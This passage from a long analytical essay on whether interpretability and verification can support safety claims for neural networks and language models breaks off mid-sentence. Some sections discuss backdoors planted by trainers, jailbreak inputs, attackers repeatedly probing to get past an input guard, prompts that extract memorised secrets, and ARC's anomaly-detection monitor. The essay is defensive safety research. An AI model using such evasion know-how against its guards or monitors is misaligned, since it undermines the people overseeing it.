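The aim is to find components, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. The motivation, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it is natural to look for them there instead of in the activations.

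The components sum to the network's weights whatever the input is, but researchers have to learn from data which components matter on which inputs. The earliest method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, kept the components with the highest attribution scores for a group of examples. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, trains a function to predict how important each component is on a given input, then removes random amounts of the components predicted to be unimportant to check that the output stays the same.

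Both methods had mostly worked on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a third, called VPD, that decomposes a whole language model. VPD also replaces some of the random removals with adversarial ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible, much like the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues used in their proofs. Adversarial removal rules out cases where a component seems unimportant only because the researchers removed it in a harmless way. But the adversarial search covers only what to remove, not the input text, so a component that is idle on all the training text can still become important on some other input.

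Another approach is to train a network that is easier to interpret. OpenAI researchers did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the weights to be zero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss. Ablating these circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, which showed that the circuits were necessary. The researchers could always make a circuit more accurate, but only by including more connections.

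*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in Pythia-70M, a dense control model. The paper also warns that an explanation based on one distribution can mislead, because the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

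Sparsity should help with untested inputs because each neuron has fewer incoming connections, so it is more realistic to trace all of them back to the text. But the published circuits cover only particular tasks. Companies also deploy dense models, so a finding about a sparse model has to hold for a dense one too. The OpenAI researchers experimented with linear maps, which they call bridges, that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one.

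### Are neurons readable already?

Several studies in 2026 suggest that this effort may be partly unnecessary because the neurons of ordinary models are easier to understand than most researchers believed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

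Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related ones, and between 2 and 4 percent were not yet understood. Many poles that seemed to mix functions came from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as a single function.

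If these figures hold up, they remove one obstacle to a global account, but a large part of the problem remains. The biggest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. If 2 to 4 percent of its poles were as obscure as those in Qwen3-32B, that would be 53,000 to 106,000 poles, any of which could matter on some input.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of those neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9 percent. This is an average, so the loss on some tokens could have risen much more. If the loss averaged 2 per token, a 2.9 percent rise would be 0.058. The same average could come from a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and no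 change on the rest, which would make the right token about 330 times less likely where the rise occurred.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is impressive for short descriptions, but they would be less useful for finding rare activations. If the judge were wrong about 5 percent of random passages and a neuron were active in one passage in a thousand, the judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case.

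The agents could use the descriptions to write text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. This is the most relevant result for untested inputs, because the descriptions predicted something outside the data. But it also means that 10 billion tokens were not enough to show how strongly those neurons can respond.

Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons contribute to the output instead of only what activates them. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. The John neuron is consistent with this, since it contributes the same thing in both of its contexts. They also found that moving a neuron's output to most other layers leaves its meaning roughly the same. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

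In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. This helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained in, including backdoors. Working from the weights has an advantage over testing, because the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger first. But the method needs a trustworthy earlier version of the model, and its success on planted behaviors doesn't establish that a model is safe when the method finds nothing.

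### Objections to the neuron results

Critics have questioned both the evidence and how much it covers. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

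*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous analysis (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied Tigges and colleagues' loss limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model is therefore sparser by this measure, but a complete account of what it does on a single token has about twenty times as many parts as one for the smallest.

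The choice of text is a more direct problem for claims about all inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026), another pseudonymous author, asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from and lists kinds of text that would be a harder test, including gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells us more about what the model will do than we would learn by just reading the prompt.

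Most of the recent progress therefore comes from combining the weights with text samples, and the descriptions of what activates a neuron depend on those samples. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long focused on fully understanding models' mechanisms but shifted over the past year toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

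### One attention head across the training distribution

Olah prefers global accounts, but he would reluctantly accept basing some parts of an explanation on the whole training distribution if there were a compelling theoretical argument that this captures everything and will generalize. Relying on such an explanation means assuming that whatever matters on the inputs of concern also appeared in the training text often enough for researchers to notice.

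The best-known attempt concerns one of the two negative name-mover heads in the indirect-object circuit, which are puzzling on that task because they lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied this head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and concluded that it has one main role everywhere, which the paper calls copy suppression. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. This prediction causes the head to attend back to "love" and lower its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

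Some of the evidence comes from the weights and covers GPT-2's whole vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended only to a given token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token's logit was among the ten that fell the most. They then calculated where the head would attend if earlier layers predicted a given token. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the head would attend to that token more than to any other.

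These calculations assume that each position carries information about one token and nothing else, which isn't true in real text. McDougall and colleagues therefore checked the first result on OpenWebText. In 78.2 percent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. They acknowledge that the idealized calculation of attention doesn't fully match how the head behaves.

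To measure how much of the head they had explained, they deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the attended token. The share explained is

1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average KL divergence from the full model when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the average when the head's direct effect is removed. If D_removed were 0.0100 and D_kept were 0.0023, copy suppression would account for 77 percent of the head's direct effect. The measured share was 76.9 percent overall and 88.1 percent on the 1 percent of the text where removing the head made the most difference.

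This broader account also helped explain why GPT-2 does almost as well on the narrow task without its name movers. Wang and colleagues had attributed this to backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39 percent of the compensation. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads suppress it less, which offsets part of the loss. The label "negative name mover" describes what the head does to names in the templates, but "copy suppression" predicts this response as well as what the head does with "love" and "Adobe".

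The study explains one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and the explanation has two gaps that matter for extending it to new inputs. First, it describes what the head does when active, but not exactly when or how strongly the head becomes active, which a prediction for a new prompt would also need. Second, 76.9 percent is an average, and the other 23.1 percent could reflect an imprecise description of copy suppression or a separate function that matters on only a few texts. Testing on more of the training data would help tell these apart, but it can't cover inputs that training never included, and a jailbreak may be one of them.

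### Predicting which answers are right

An explanation that has correctly predicted behavior on several new kinds of input seems more trustworthy on the next kind. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the mechanism behind a model's right answers on ordinary prompts helps predict which of its answers will be right on altered prompts.

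Their method needs a simple causal model of the task. For indirect objects, it contains a variable that records whether the right name came first or second. The researchers located each variable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by searching for directions in its activations that they could swap between prompts. If r_base is the vector of activations on one prompt and r_src the vector on another, the swap produces

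r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

QᵀQ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, so the new vector has the variable's value from the second prompt and everything else from the first. The search looks for the Q that makes the model's output change as the causal model predicts.

Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model is right on an altered prompt. They take the variable's value from that prompt and insert it into runs on many ordinary prompts. Suppose the model answered with the first of the two names in the altered prompt. If it reached that answer in the usual way, the inserted value should make it choose the first name on the ordinary prompts too. The score is the fraction of these runs that give the expected output.

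They compared it with two common alternatives. One uses the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe on the activations at the prompt's last token to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. These are some of the ten altered settings:

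| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Is an item's price within a range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Recalling facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
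| Multiple-choice questions, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, with an average AUC 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. Many internal features predicted correct answers on ordinary prompts, but few still did so on altered ones, and those were mostly the features the model used to do the task. On the indirect-object task, the probe's AUC fell from 0.82 on ordinary prompts to 0.44 on rephrased templates, which is worse than guessing.

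This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can be useful outside the domain where researchers found it. The advantage was smaller where they knew less about the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions, which range from law to abstract algebra, the causal model covered little more than the format. On unaltered questions of this kind, confidence did slightly better (0.81 against 0.79). A variable can also pass the swap test almost perfectly and still be a poor predictor. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes some variables easily whether or not it answers correctly.

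The changes were also mild in that the task stayed the same and only details that shouldn't affect the answer varied. The method can't be used for a task without a causal model, and "never deceive the operator" doesn't have one yet. When the method compares the inserted value with the model's own answer, it can miss an error in which the model clearly computes the wrong value and then uses it in the usual way.

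The method is also limited because it can score a new input only after someone has run the model on it. The score can help people decide whether to trust an answer the model has already given. For inputs that nobody has run, there is only the general success rate, which is an average over the changes the researchers chose.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they test a chemical on rats to find out what it does to people. They could justify the inference by showing that the chemical works through the same mechanism in both. But to show that, they would seemingly need to know already how it works in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

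Steel replies that researchers can study the mechanism thoroughly in the animal and then compare it with the human one only at the stages where important differences are likely. They can often skip earlier stages too, because any difference there that affects the outcome has to show up at a later stage. Steel calls this comparative process tracing.

One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from molds that grow on grain and nuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. In both animals the liver converts it into a form that damages DNA, but mice are much better at neutralizing that form. Researchers can compare this stage in human tissue without giving anyone the poison, and the comparison suggests that people are more like rats. This breaks the circle because the comparison requires only partial knowledge of what happens in people.

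Generalizing from tested to untested prompts is partly easier than generalizing from rats to people. Rats and people have different livers, but a neural network processes every prompt with the same weights, so only the active parts and the signals they carry can differ. Researchers can also record every activation on a new prompt, while biologists can't make such a complete recording of a person.

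However, the circularity recurs in another form. To record the activations, researchers have to run the model, which also gives them its output. The comparison is useful if they can't judge the output directly, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. But it can support a claim about prompts that nobody has run only if one comparison somehow covers many of them.

Steel's shortcut also works less well in a transformer, because it relies on a late stage that every relevant difference has to pass through. A component in a transformer can add its output to the residual stream and bypass any given set of later heads. For instance, comparing the name movers on two prompts would miss an MLP layer that promotes the wrong name without affecting those heads. The only stage that nothing can bypass is the final vector at the last position, but comparing that vector is almost the same as comparing outputs.

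Researchers still need to know where differences are likely. Biologists have compared many species and have some idea of which organs and enzymes vary. Researchers are starting to learn similar things about language models by testing circuits on different versions of a prompt, for instance that the order of two names can matter. This knowledge justifies confidence about ordinary changes of wording, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor, because whoever trains the model can put the difference wherever researchers are least likely to look.

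### How far a relationship holds

A relationship can be useful without holding everywhere, provided that researchers know its limits. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes to change the things it relates. A barometer's reading and the weather are not related in this way, since moving the needle doesn't bring a storm. The force of a spring and the distance someone stretches it are, and the relationship is approximately

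F = kx

Stretching a spring twice as far doubles the force, until the metal deforms and the formula stops working. For Woodward, this limit doesn't make the formula false or unexplanatory, because invariance comes in degrees and a relationship can explain what happens within a range of changes without being a universal law.

Mechanistic explanations fit this description well. Ablating a head or swapping activations is an intervention, so a circuit that passes such tests describes a relationship that is invariant over the tested interventions and inputs. But we can't tell from the relationship alone where it stops holding. The formula for the spring has no term for the metal's strength, just as f(x) = x had no term for the silent ReLU neuron.

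A claim may hold over only a narrow range. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, and they tend to assume that adding more of the same vector produces more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths, so its effect at one strength did not predict its effect at another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward a task of their own but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated one.

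Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way, so they show that a model can respond like this, but not that most directions have this effect. They refute a worst-case claim that assumes effects grow in proportion, but an average-case claim about directions that nobody chose adversarially could still be true.

To apply the idea of invariance, researchers should state the range of inputs over which an explanation is meant to hold and test the edges of that range. For example, if they say that a head marks the year in a date, they should say which years they tried. Even then, sampling within the range only supports a claim about how well the explanation holds on average.

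### The claims that each ground can support

Reading the weights is the only method that could support a claim about all inputs on its own, because the others all start from inputs someone has run. Even reading the weights may fail if a malicious trainer has hidden a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

| Ground | Premise | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | The account includes every connection that could matter, and researchers can tell which inputs activate each part | An all-inputs claim in principle, but mostly average claims for language models so far, because descriptions of the parts depend on samples of text |
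| Testing on the whole training distribution | Whatever matters on the inputs of concern was common enough in training to show up in the tests | An average claim about text like the training data |
| Predicting new cases | The next change of inputs resembles the changes already tried | An average claim about those kinds of change, and a fallible score for any single input that researchers run |
| Similarity of mechanism | Every difference that matters appears at the stages that researchers compare | A worst-case claim about a stated domain if a proof covers the comparison, and otherwise an average claim |

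## Safety claims limited to inputs that can be listed or checked

Developers who can't extend an explanation to new inputs can try to keep those inputs away from the network instead. A safety claim of this kind has four parts:

1. A stated domain D.
2. Evidence that the system is safe on D.
3. A guard, which is a check that recognizes inputs outside D.
4. A safe response for when the guard fires, such as refusing a request or handing control to a pilot.

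If the guard recognizes every input outside D, nobody has to predict what the network does on those inputs. If it misses some, the claim needs an estimate of how much harm they could cause.

### How much risk remains

Let p_in be the share of requests inside D and p_out the share outside. Let e be the system's failure rate inside D, m the guard's miss rate (the fraction of outside inputs that it lets through), and h the fraction of missed inputs on which the network does harm. The probability that a request leads to harm is at most

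p_in · e + p_out · m · h

The guard may also reject some inputs inside D by mistake. This makes the system less useful but doesn't add failures, so the bound still holds if the safe response is harmless. Handing control to an unprepared pilot may cause harm, and developers would then have to add that risk to the bound.

Suppose a system receives one million requests, 5 percent of them outside D, the set of inputs the explanation covers, and its guard misses 2 percent of those outside requests. The guard stops 49,000 of these 50,000 requests, and the other 1,000 reach the system even though the explanation doesn't cover them. If the failure rate inside D is one in 10,000, the 950,000 requests there lead to 95 failures. The total number of failures is then at most 95 + 1,000h, where h is the failure rate among the 1,000 requests the guard missed.

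Without evidence about the missed inputs, the cautious choice is h = 1, which gives 1,095 harmful outcomes, or 0.11 percent of requests. Testing the network on random inputs from outside D wouldn't give a reliable value for h, because the inputs that get past a guard may be unusual. In this example, a perfect proof of safety inside D would prevent 95 harmful outcomes, while halving the guard's miss rate would prevent up to 500.

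### When someone chooses the inputs

These figures describe an ordinary mix of requests. An attacker can change the mix by sending only inputs from outside D, which raises p_out from 0.05 to 1. If the attacker finds an input that the guard misses and sends it repeatedly, m also becomes 1, and choosing the most harmful such input can raise h to 1. The bound is then 1, so it rules out nothing.

Finding such an input may not take long. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of getting past the guard, 35 attempts give a better than even chance of success, and 149 give a 95 percent chance. An attacker who knows of one failing input in D can also raise the failure rate inside D by sending that input every time.

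Only e = 0 and m = 0 avoid this problem, because the bound is then zero for any mix of inputs. The first condition is a worst-case claim about D, and the second requires a guard that never misses.

### Operational design domains

Some networks in aviation come close to meeting both conditions, because they take only a few numbers as input. In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a machine-learning component is meant to work. Torens and Gupta (2025) of the German Aerospace Center give examples of such conditions, including an altitude range, weather limits, a permitted area, and flights only between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

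In its guidance, EASA also expects developers to monitor whether inputs are inside the domain. When they aren't, another function has to take over from the network and keep the operation safe. EASA considers this monitoring relatively simple when there are few input variables, but potentially much more complicated for images and language.

The evidence for inputs inside the domain is usually too weak to support a worst-case claim. EASA notes that the error estimates it expects from developers are averages, and that safety assessments should account for this. For now, it plans to exclude machine learning from components at the highest criticality levels.

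Developers also have to decide what the domain should contain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA requires a domain but gives no further guidance on how to define one, and proposes a tabular format for defining it. The rules are still changing, and EASA invited comments on a new draft until August 12, 2026 (*EASA Releases Latest Issue of Its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for Comment*, 2026).

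### Safety Nets

One way to get a failure rate of exactly zero is to run the network on every input in D and store a correction for each one it gets wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions.

The networks are simplified versions of part of ACAS X, a planned replacement for an existing collision avoidance system. ACAS X relies on tables that score every advisory, such as "do not climb", in every situation. Even a heavily reduced version needs about 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have only 512 MB. A neural network can approximate such a table in much less space, but with some errors.

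Christensen and colleagues made the inputs countable by using a grid with a limited number of values for each variable. The grid for the vertical system has 65 relative altitudes, 39 vertical speeds for each aircraft, and 41 times until the aircraft are closest, for a total of 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 combinations. A separate network handles each possible previous advisory, and the horizontal system also has separate networks for different times.

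| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | Distance, bearing, relative heading | Relative altitude, two vertical speeds, time |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size with corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers trained the networks on the whole grid, with no separate test set, because they wanted the networks to memorize a known table. They then compared each network's advisory with the table's at every grid point and stored the table's wherever the two differed. The horizontal system needed about 7,500 corrections and the vertical one about 814,000. In use, the system checks the stored corrections first and runs the network only if it finds none.

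The sweep establishes that the combined system gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point. This holds however poor the network is, since a worse network only needs more corrections. Showing that the table's advice is safe requires separate evidence.

Christensen and colleagues list eleven EASA objectives that the method fulfills or partly addresses. One is to limit how much worse a network might do on new data than on its training data. Statistical theory usually gives very loose limits for large networks, but here the difference is exactly zero on the grid, because no grid point is new. Other objectives are to check the trained network, and the version installed in the aircraft, against their requirements, and to provide evidence of stable behavior across the whole domain. The list is the researchers' own assessment, not an approval by EASA.

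### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are rarely on a grid point, so the system rounds each input to the nearest one. Above 4,000 feet, for example, the grid has one altitude every 1,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder 5,400 feet above as if it were 5,000 feet above. Rounding makes the output between grid points completely predictable, but the sweep doesn't show that the advice for 5,000 feet is right for 5,400. The original tables interpolate between neighboring points instead of rounding.

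An earlier Safety Net came closer to covering the gaps between individually checked inputs. Its designers divided a reduced version of the horizontal problem into 304,000 boxes, used formal verification to check the network across each whole box, and stored table entries for the boxes that failed. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own method to continuous ranges for future work.

The guard is a set of range checks on the inputs. If the measurements are accurate, the checks catch every out-of-range input, but they can't detect a faulty sensor that reports a wrong value within the permitted range. The researchers leave the safe response to the aircraft's other systems.

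The domain also covers far fewer conditions than real flight. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at exactly 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the standards for ACAS X cover speeds up to 600 knots. A guard that strictly enforced this assumption would reject almost every real encounter.

Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the standards' full ranges would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the horizontal system. Their small horizontal system takes 20 microseconds per input on a workstation processor. At that speed, evaluating 1.2 billion points would take about seven hours, but adding three more variables with 40 values each would raise this to about 49 years.

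### Finding the unsafe inputs in a region

Formal verification can cover continuous ranges of inputs without a grid. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) explains that such a claim consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The claim is true if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition, so the precondition defines D.

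If a safety claim is false, an ordinary verifier returns a single counterexample. Developers may want to exclude only the unsafe parts of the domain, and to do that they need to know where all the unsafe inputs are. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, describe a way to measure exactly what share of inputs is unsafe. Their algorithm uses a verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains any unsafe input, then whether it contains any safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the region in half and repeats the process on each half until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. In a toy example with 10,201 possible inputs, it found that 8,951, or 87.7 percent, were unsafe.

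The number of splits can grow very quickly. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took more than three hours. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind. A method that is fast in every case is therefore unlikely to exist.

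A randomized method can estimate, with at least 99 percent confidence, a range for the share of a region's inputs on which a network breaks a safety rule. For one network in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance benchmark with five inputs, the method took four hours to estimate that share at between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. This range is more informative than one counterexample, but it doesn't locate all the unsafe inputs.

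A related task is to find the region of inputs that leads to a chosen output. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, compared several methods on small networks for vertical collision avoidance, including these three:

| Method | Share of the region found | Wrong inputs included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | None | 6,352 seconds |
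| PREMAP | 90.8% | None | 12.8 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

RF-ProVe uses decision trees to propose box-shaped regions and then tests random inputs from each box. With its settings, 1,379 tests without a wrong output are enough to conclude, with 99.9 percent confidence, that at most 0.5 percent of the inputs in a box produce wrong outputs.

If researchers list the safe inputs but miss 9 percent of them, they can use the rest as D, and the guard will reject some harmless requests. If they list the unsafe inputs instead, the 9 percent they miss will reach the network. PREMAP's boxes could support a worst-case claim, because every input in them leads to the chosen output. RF-ProVe's boxes support only an average claim, because a small fraction of their inputs lead to a different output, and an attacker could look for those.

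The exact method couldn't handle the larger control tasks in the comparison. On the hardest one, PREMAP found 78.7 percent of the region in 656 seconds, short of the 90 percent target, while RF-ProVe reached 90.1 percent in 66 seconds. Marzari and colleagues left out images, partly because two of the methods they compared already struggled with that control task.

Other methods estimate the failure rate e directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output by finding safe and unsafe regions. If the safe regions contained 97 percent of the probability and the unsafe ones 1 percent, the probability of a safe output would be between 97 and 99 percent. Like any claim about an average, this guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker chooses the inputs.

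Developers can also use lists of unsafe inputs before a system is finished. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate lists while training a safety certificate, a network that indicates which states of a controlled system are safe.

### Checking every prompt in a small domain

A language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all, but researchers can define a small set of inputs and check every one. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained two language models to memorize made-up secrets and, to varying degrees, to refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four parts, such as the user's claimed role and the form of the request.

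The experiment covered 48 combinations of a secret and a trained version of a model. In 30 of them, at least one of the 4,096 prompts made the model reveal the secret. In the other 18, none of the prompts did, which supports a worst-case claim about that set of prompts.

Sampling would have been much less reliable. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41 percent of the 30 leaking cases, mostly because some secrets leaked on very few prompts. If a secret leaks on only one prompt, an auditor has to test 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of finding the leak.

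The result of even a complete check depends on how the researchers run the model. When Feng and Stiller processed the same prompts in groups of eight, one more secret leaked, on a single prompt. Small numerical differences may matter for Safety Nets too, so a sweep should use the same numerical setup as the aircraft. The secret that leaked in Feng and Stiller's grouped run also leaked in a search that used other kinds of prompts. Their earlier result was still correct for the prompts it covered and the way they ran the model, but it did not rule out leaks on other kinds of prompts.

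An exact guard for this domain is easy to build because it only has to compare each prompt with a list. But users could then send only those 4,096 prompts, and the developer could store the answers instead of running the model.

### What an explanation adds

Checking every input of the collision avoidance networks and the language models required no knowledge of how the models work, as with addition modulo 113, so a mechanistic explanation wouldn't make the results more certain. It can still help developers improve the network. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the horizontal networks have trouble with angles because bearings of −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. They suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead, which would put the two ends together, much as the modular addition networks place numbers on a circle.

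When every input can be checked, the network may be unnecessary, because a table could store the answers instead. A plain array with one byte for the best advisory at each grid point would take about 35 MiB for the whole vertical system and 2 MiB for the horizontal one, less than the Safety Nets currently take. The researchers estimate that more efficient storage would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB. A network is more useful when the table is too large to store, but there may then also be too many inputs to check.

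An explanation matters more when there are too many inputs to run. It can shorten a proof, as it did for the networks that find the largest number. Feng and Stiller show mathematically why some structures allow such shortcuts. Consider a simplified model with one attention head that chooses between two outputs according to whether this score is positive:

β + A/B

Here β is a constant, and A and B are sums with one contribution from each token, a_i and b_i. Since B is always positive, the score is positive exactly when

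Σ (a_i + β · b_i) > 0

If each contribution depends only on its own token, a certifier can find the highest possible total by choosing the token with the largest contribution at each position. With 100 positions and two possible tokens at each, that takes 200 calculations instead of 2¹⁰⁰ runs. The method also works if each contribution depends on a few neighboring tokens.

With two heads, the score contains two fractions with different denominators, and the best choice at one position can depend on the choices at all the others. Feng and Stiller prove that exact certification is co-NP-complete in this case. Unless NP = co-NP, which is widely doubted, some safe models of this kind have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly. Real language models have many heads and layers, so a shortcut for certifying them would have to rely on structure that training happened to produce.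 Mechanistic explanations might help find such structure.

A claim that holds against attackers would also require the explanation to be correct on every input in D. Most circuit studies provide evidence only about averages, which isn't enough to set e to zero. Knowing how a network handles the inputs in D also doesn't by itself provide a guard. A program can check whether a sentence matches one of the 15 indirect-object templates, but no simple rule recognizes every English sentence with an indirect object. A guard for that larger domain would probably have to be another language model, and developers could estimate its miss rate only by sampling.

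## Safety claims for language models built from several local explanations

An explanation applies to a sentence only if the model processes that sentence in the way the explanation describes, and people can't tell this from the wording. For example, changing "and" to "alongside" disrupts one of the signals GPT-2 small uses to identify the indirect object, though any reader would call the task the same. So even a guard that recognized every English sentence with an indirect object would not show that the explanation applies to a given sentence.

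Language models can also do harm on inputs that clearly belong in the domain. A request to fix a bug is ordinary for a coding assistant, but the model could respond by adding a security hole. A guard against unusual requests would accept this one, and rejecting all bug-fix requests would make the assistant useless. The evidence about the model's behavior on the domain therefore has to rule out the harm, and most local explanations cover too little of that behavior to do so. For example, the indirect-object circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and the explanation is the same whether or not the sentence describes something harmful.

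One response is to define the domain as the set of inputs on which the model produces its output in the way the explanation describes, instead of defining it by the text. The guard then inspects the model's computation on each input.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, proposed a guard of this kind in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The model might predict a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to stay, or because it expects a thief to tamper with the cameras. The proposal for telling these cases apart has four steps:

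1. Collect trusted examples in which the diamond appears safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why it predicts a safe-looking diamond on these examples.
3. When the model makes the same prediction on a new input, check whether the explanation still accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, treat the input as an anomaly, for example by rejecting the plan that led to the prediction.

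Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because the cameras keep receiving light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails here, even though every pixel looks normal, because the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance.

The aim here is to flag inputs that the model handles in a new way, even if they look ordinary, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A strange input should pass if the model handles it in the usual way. If f(x) measures the behavior, such as how safe the diamond appears, the test should measure how much of the difference between f(x) and its average comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted examples.

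A real model probably has many mechanisms for one behavior, and people may not know which of them are bad. ARC's proposed test requires only an upper limit, ε, on the share of the behavior that bad mechanisms produce in the trusted examples. In the simplest case, mechanism k produces the behavior with probability p_k, and no two mechanisms operate at once. A set S of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if

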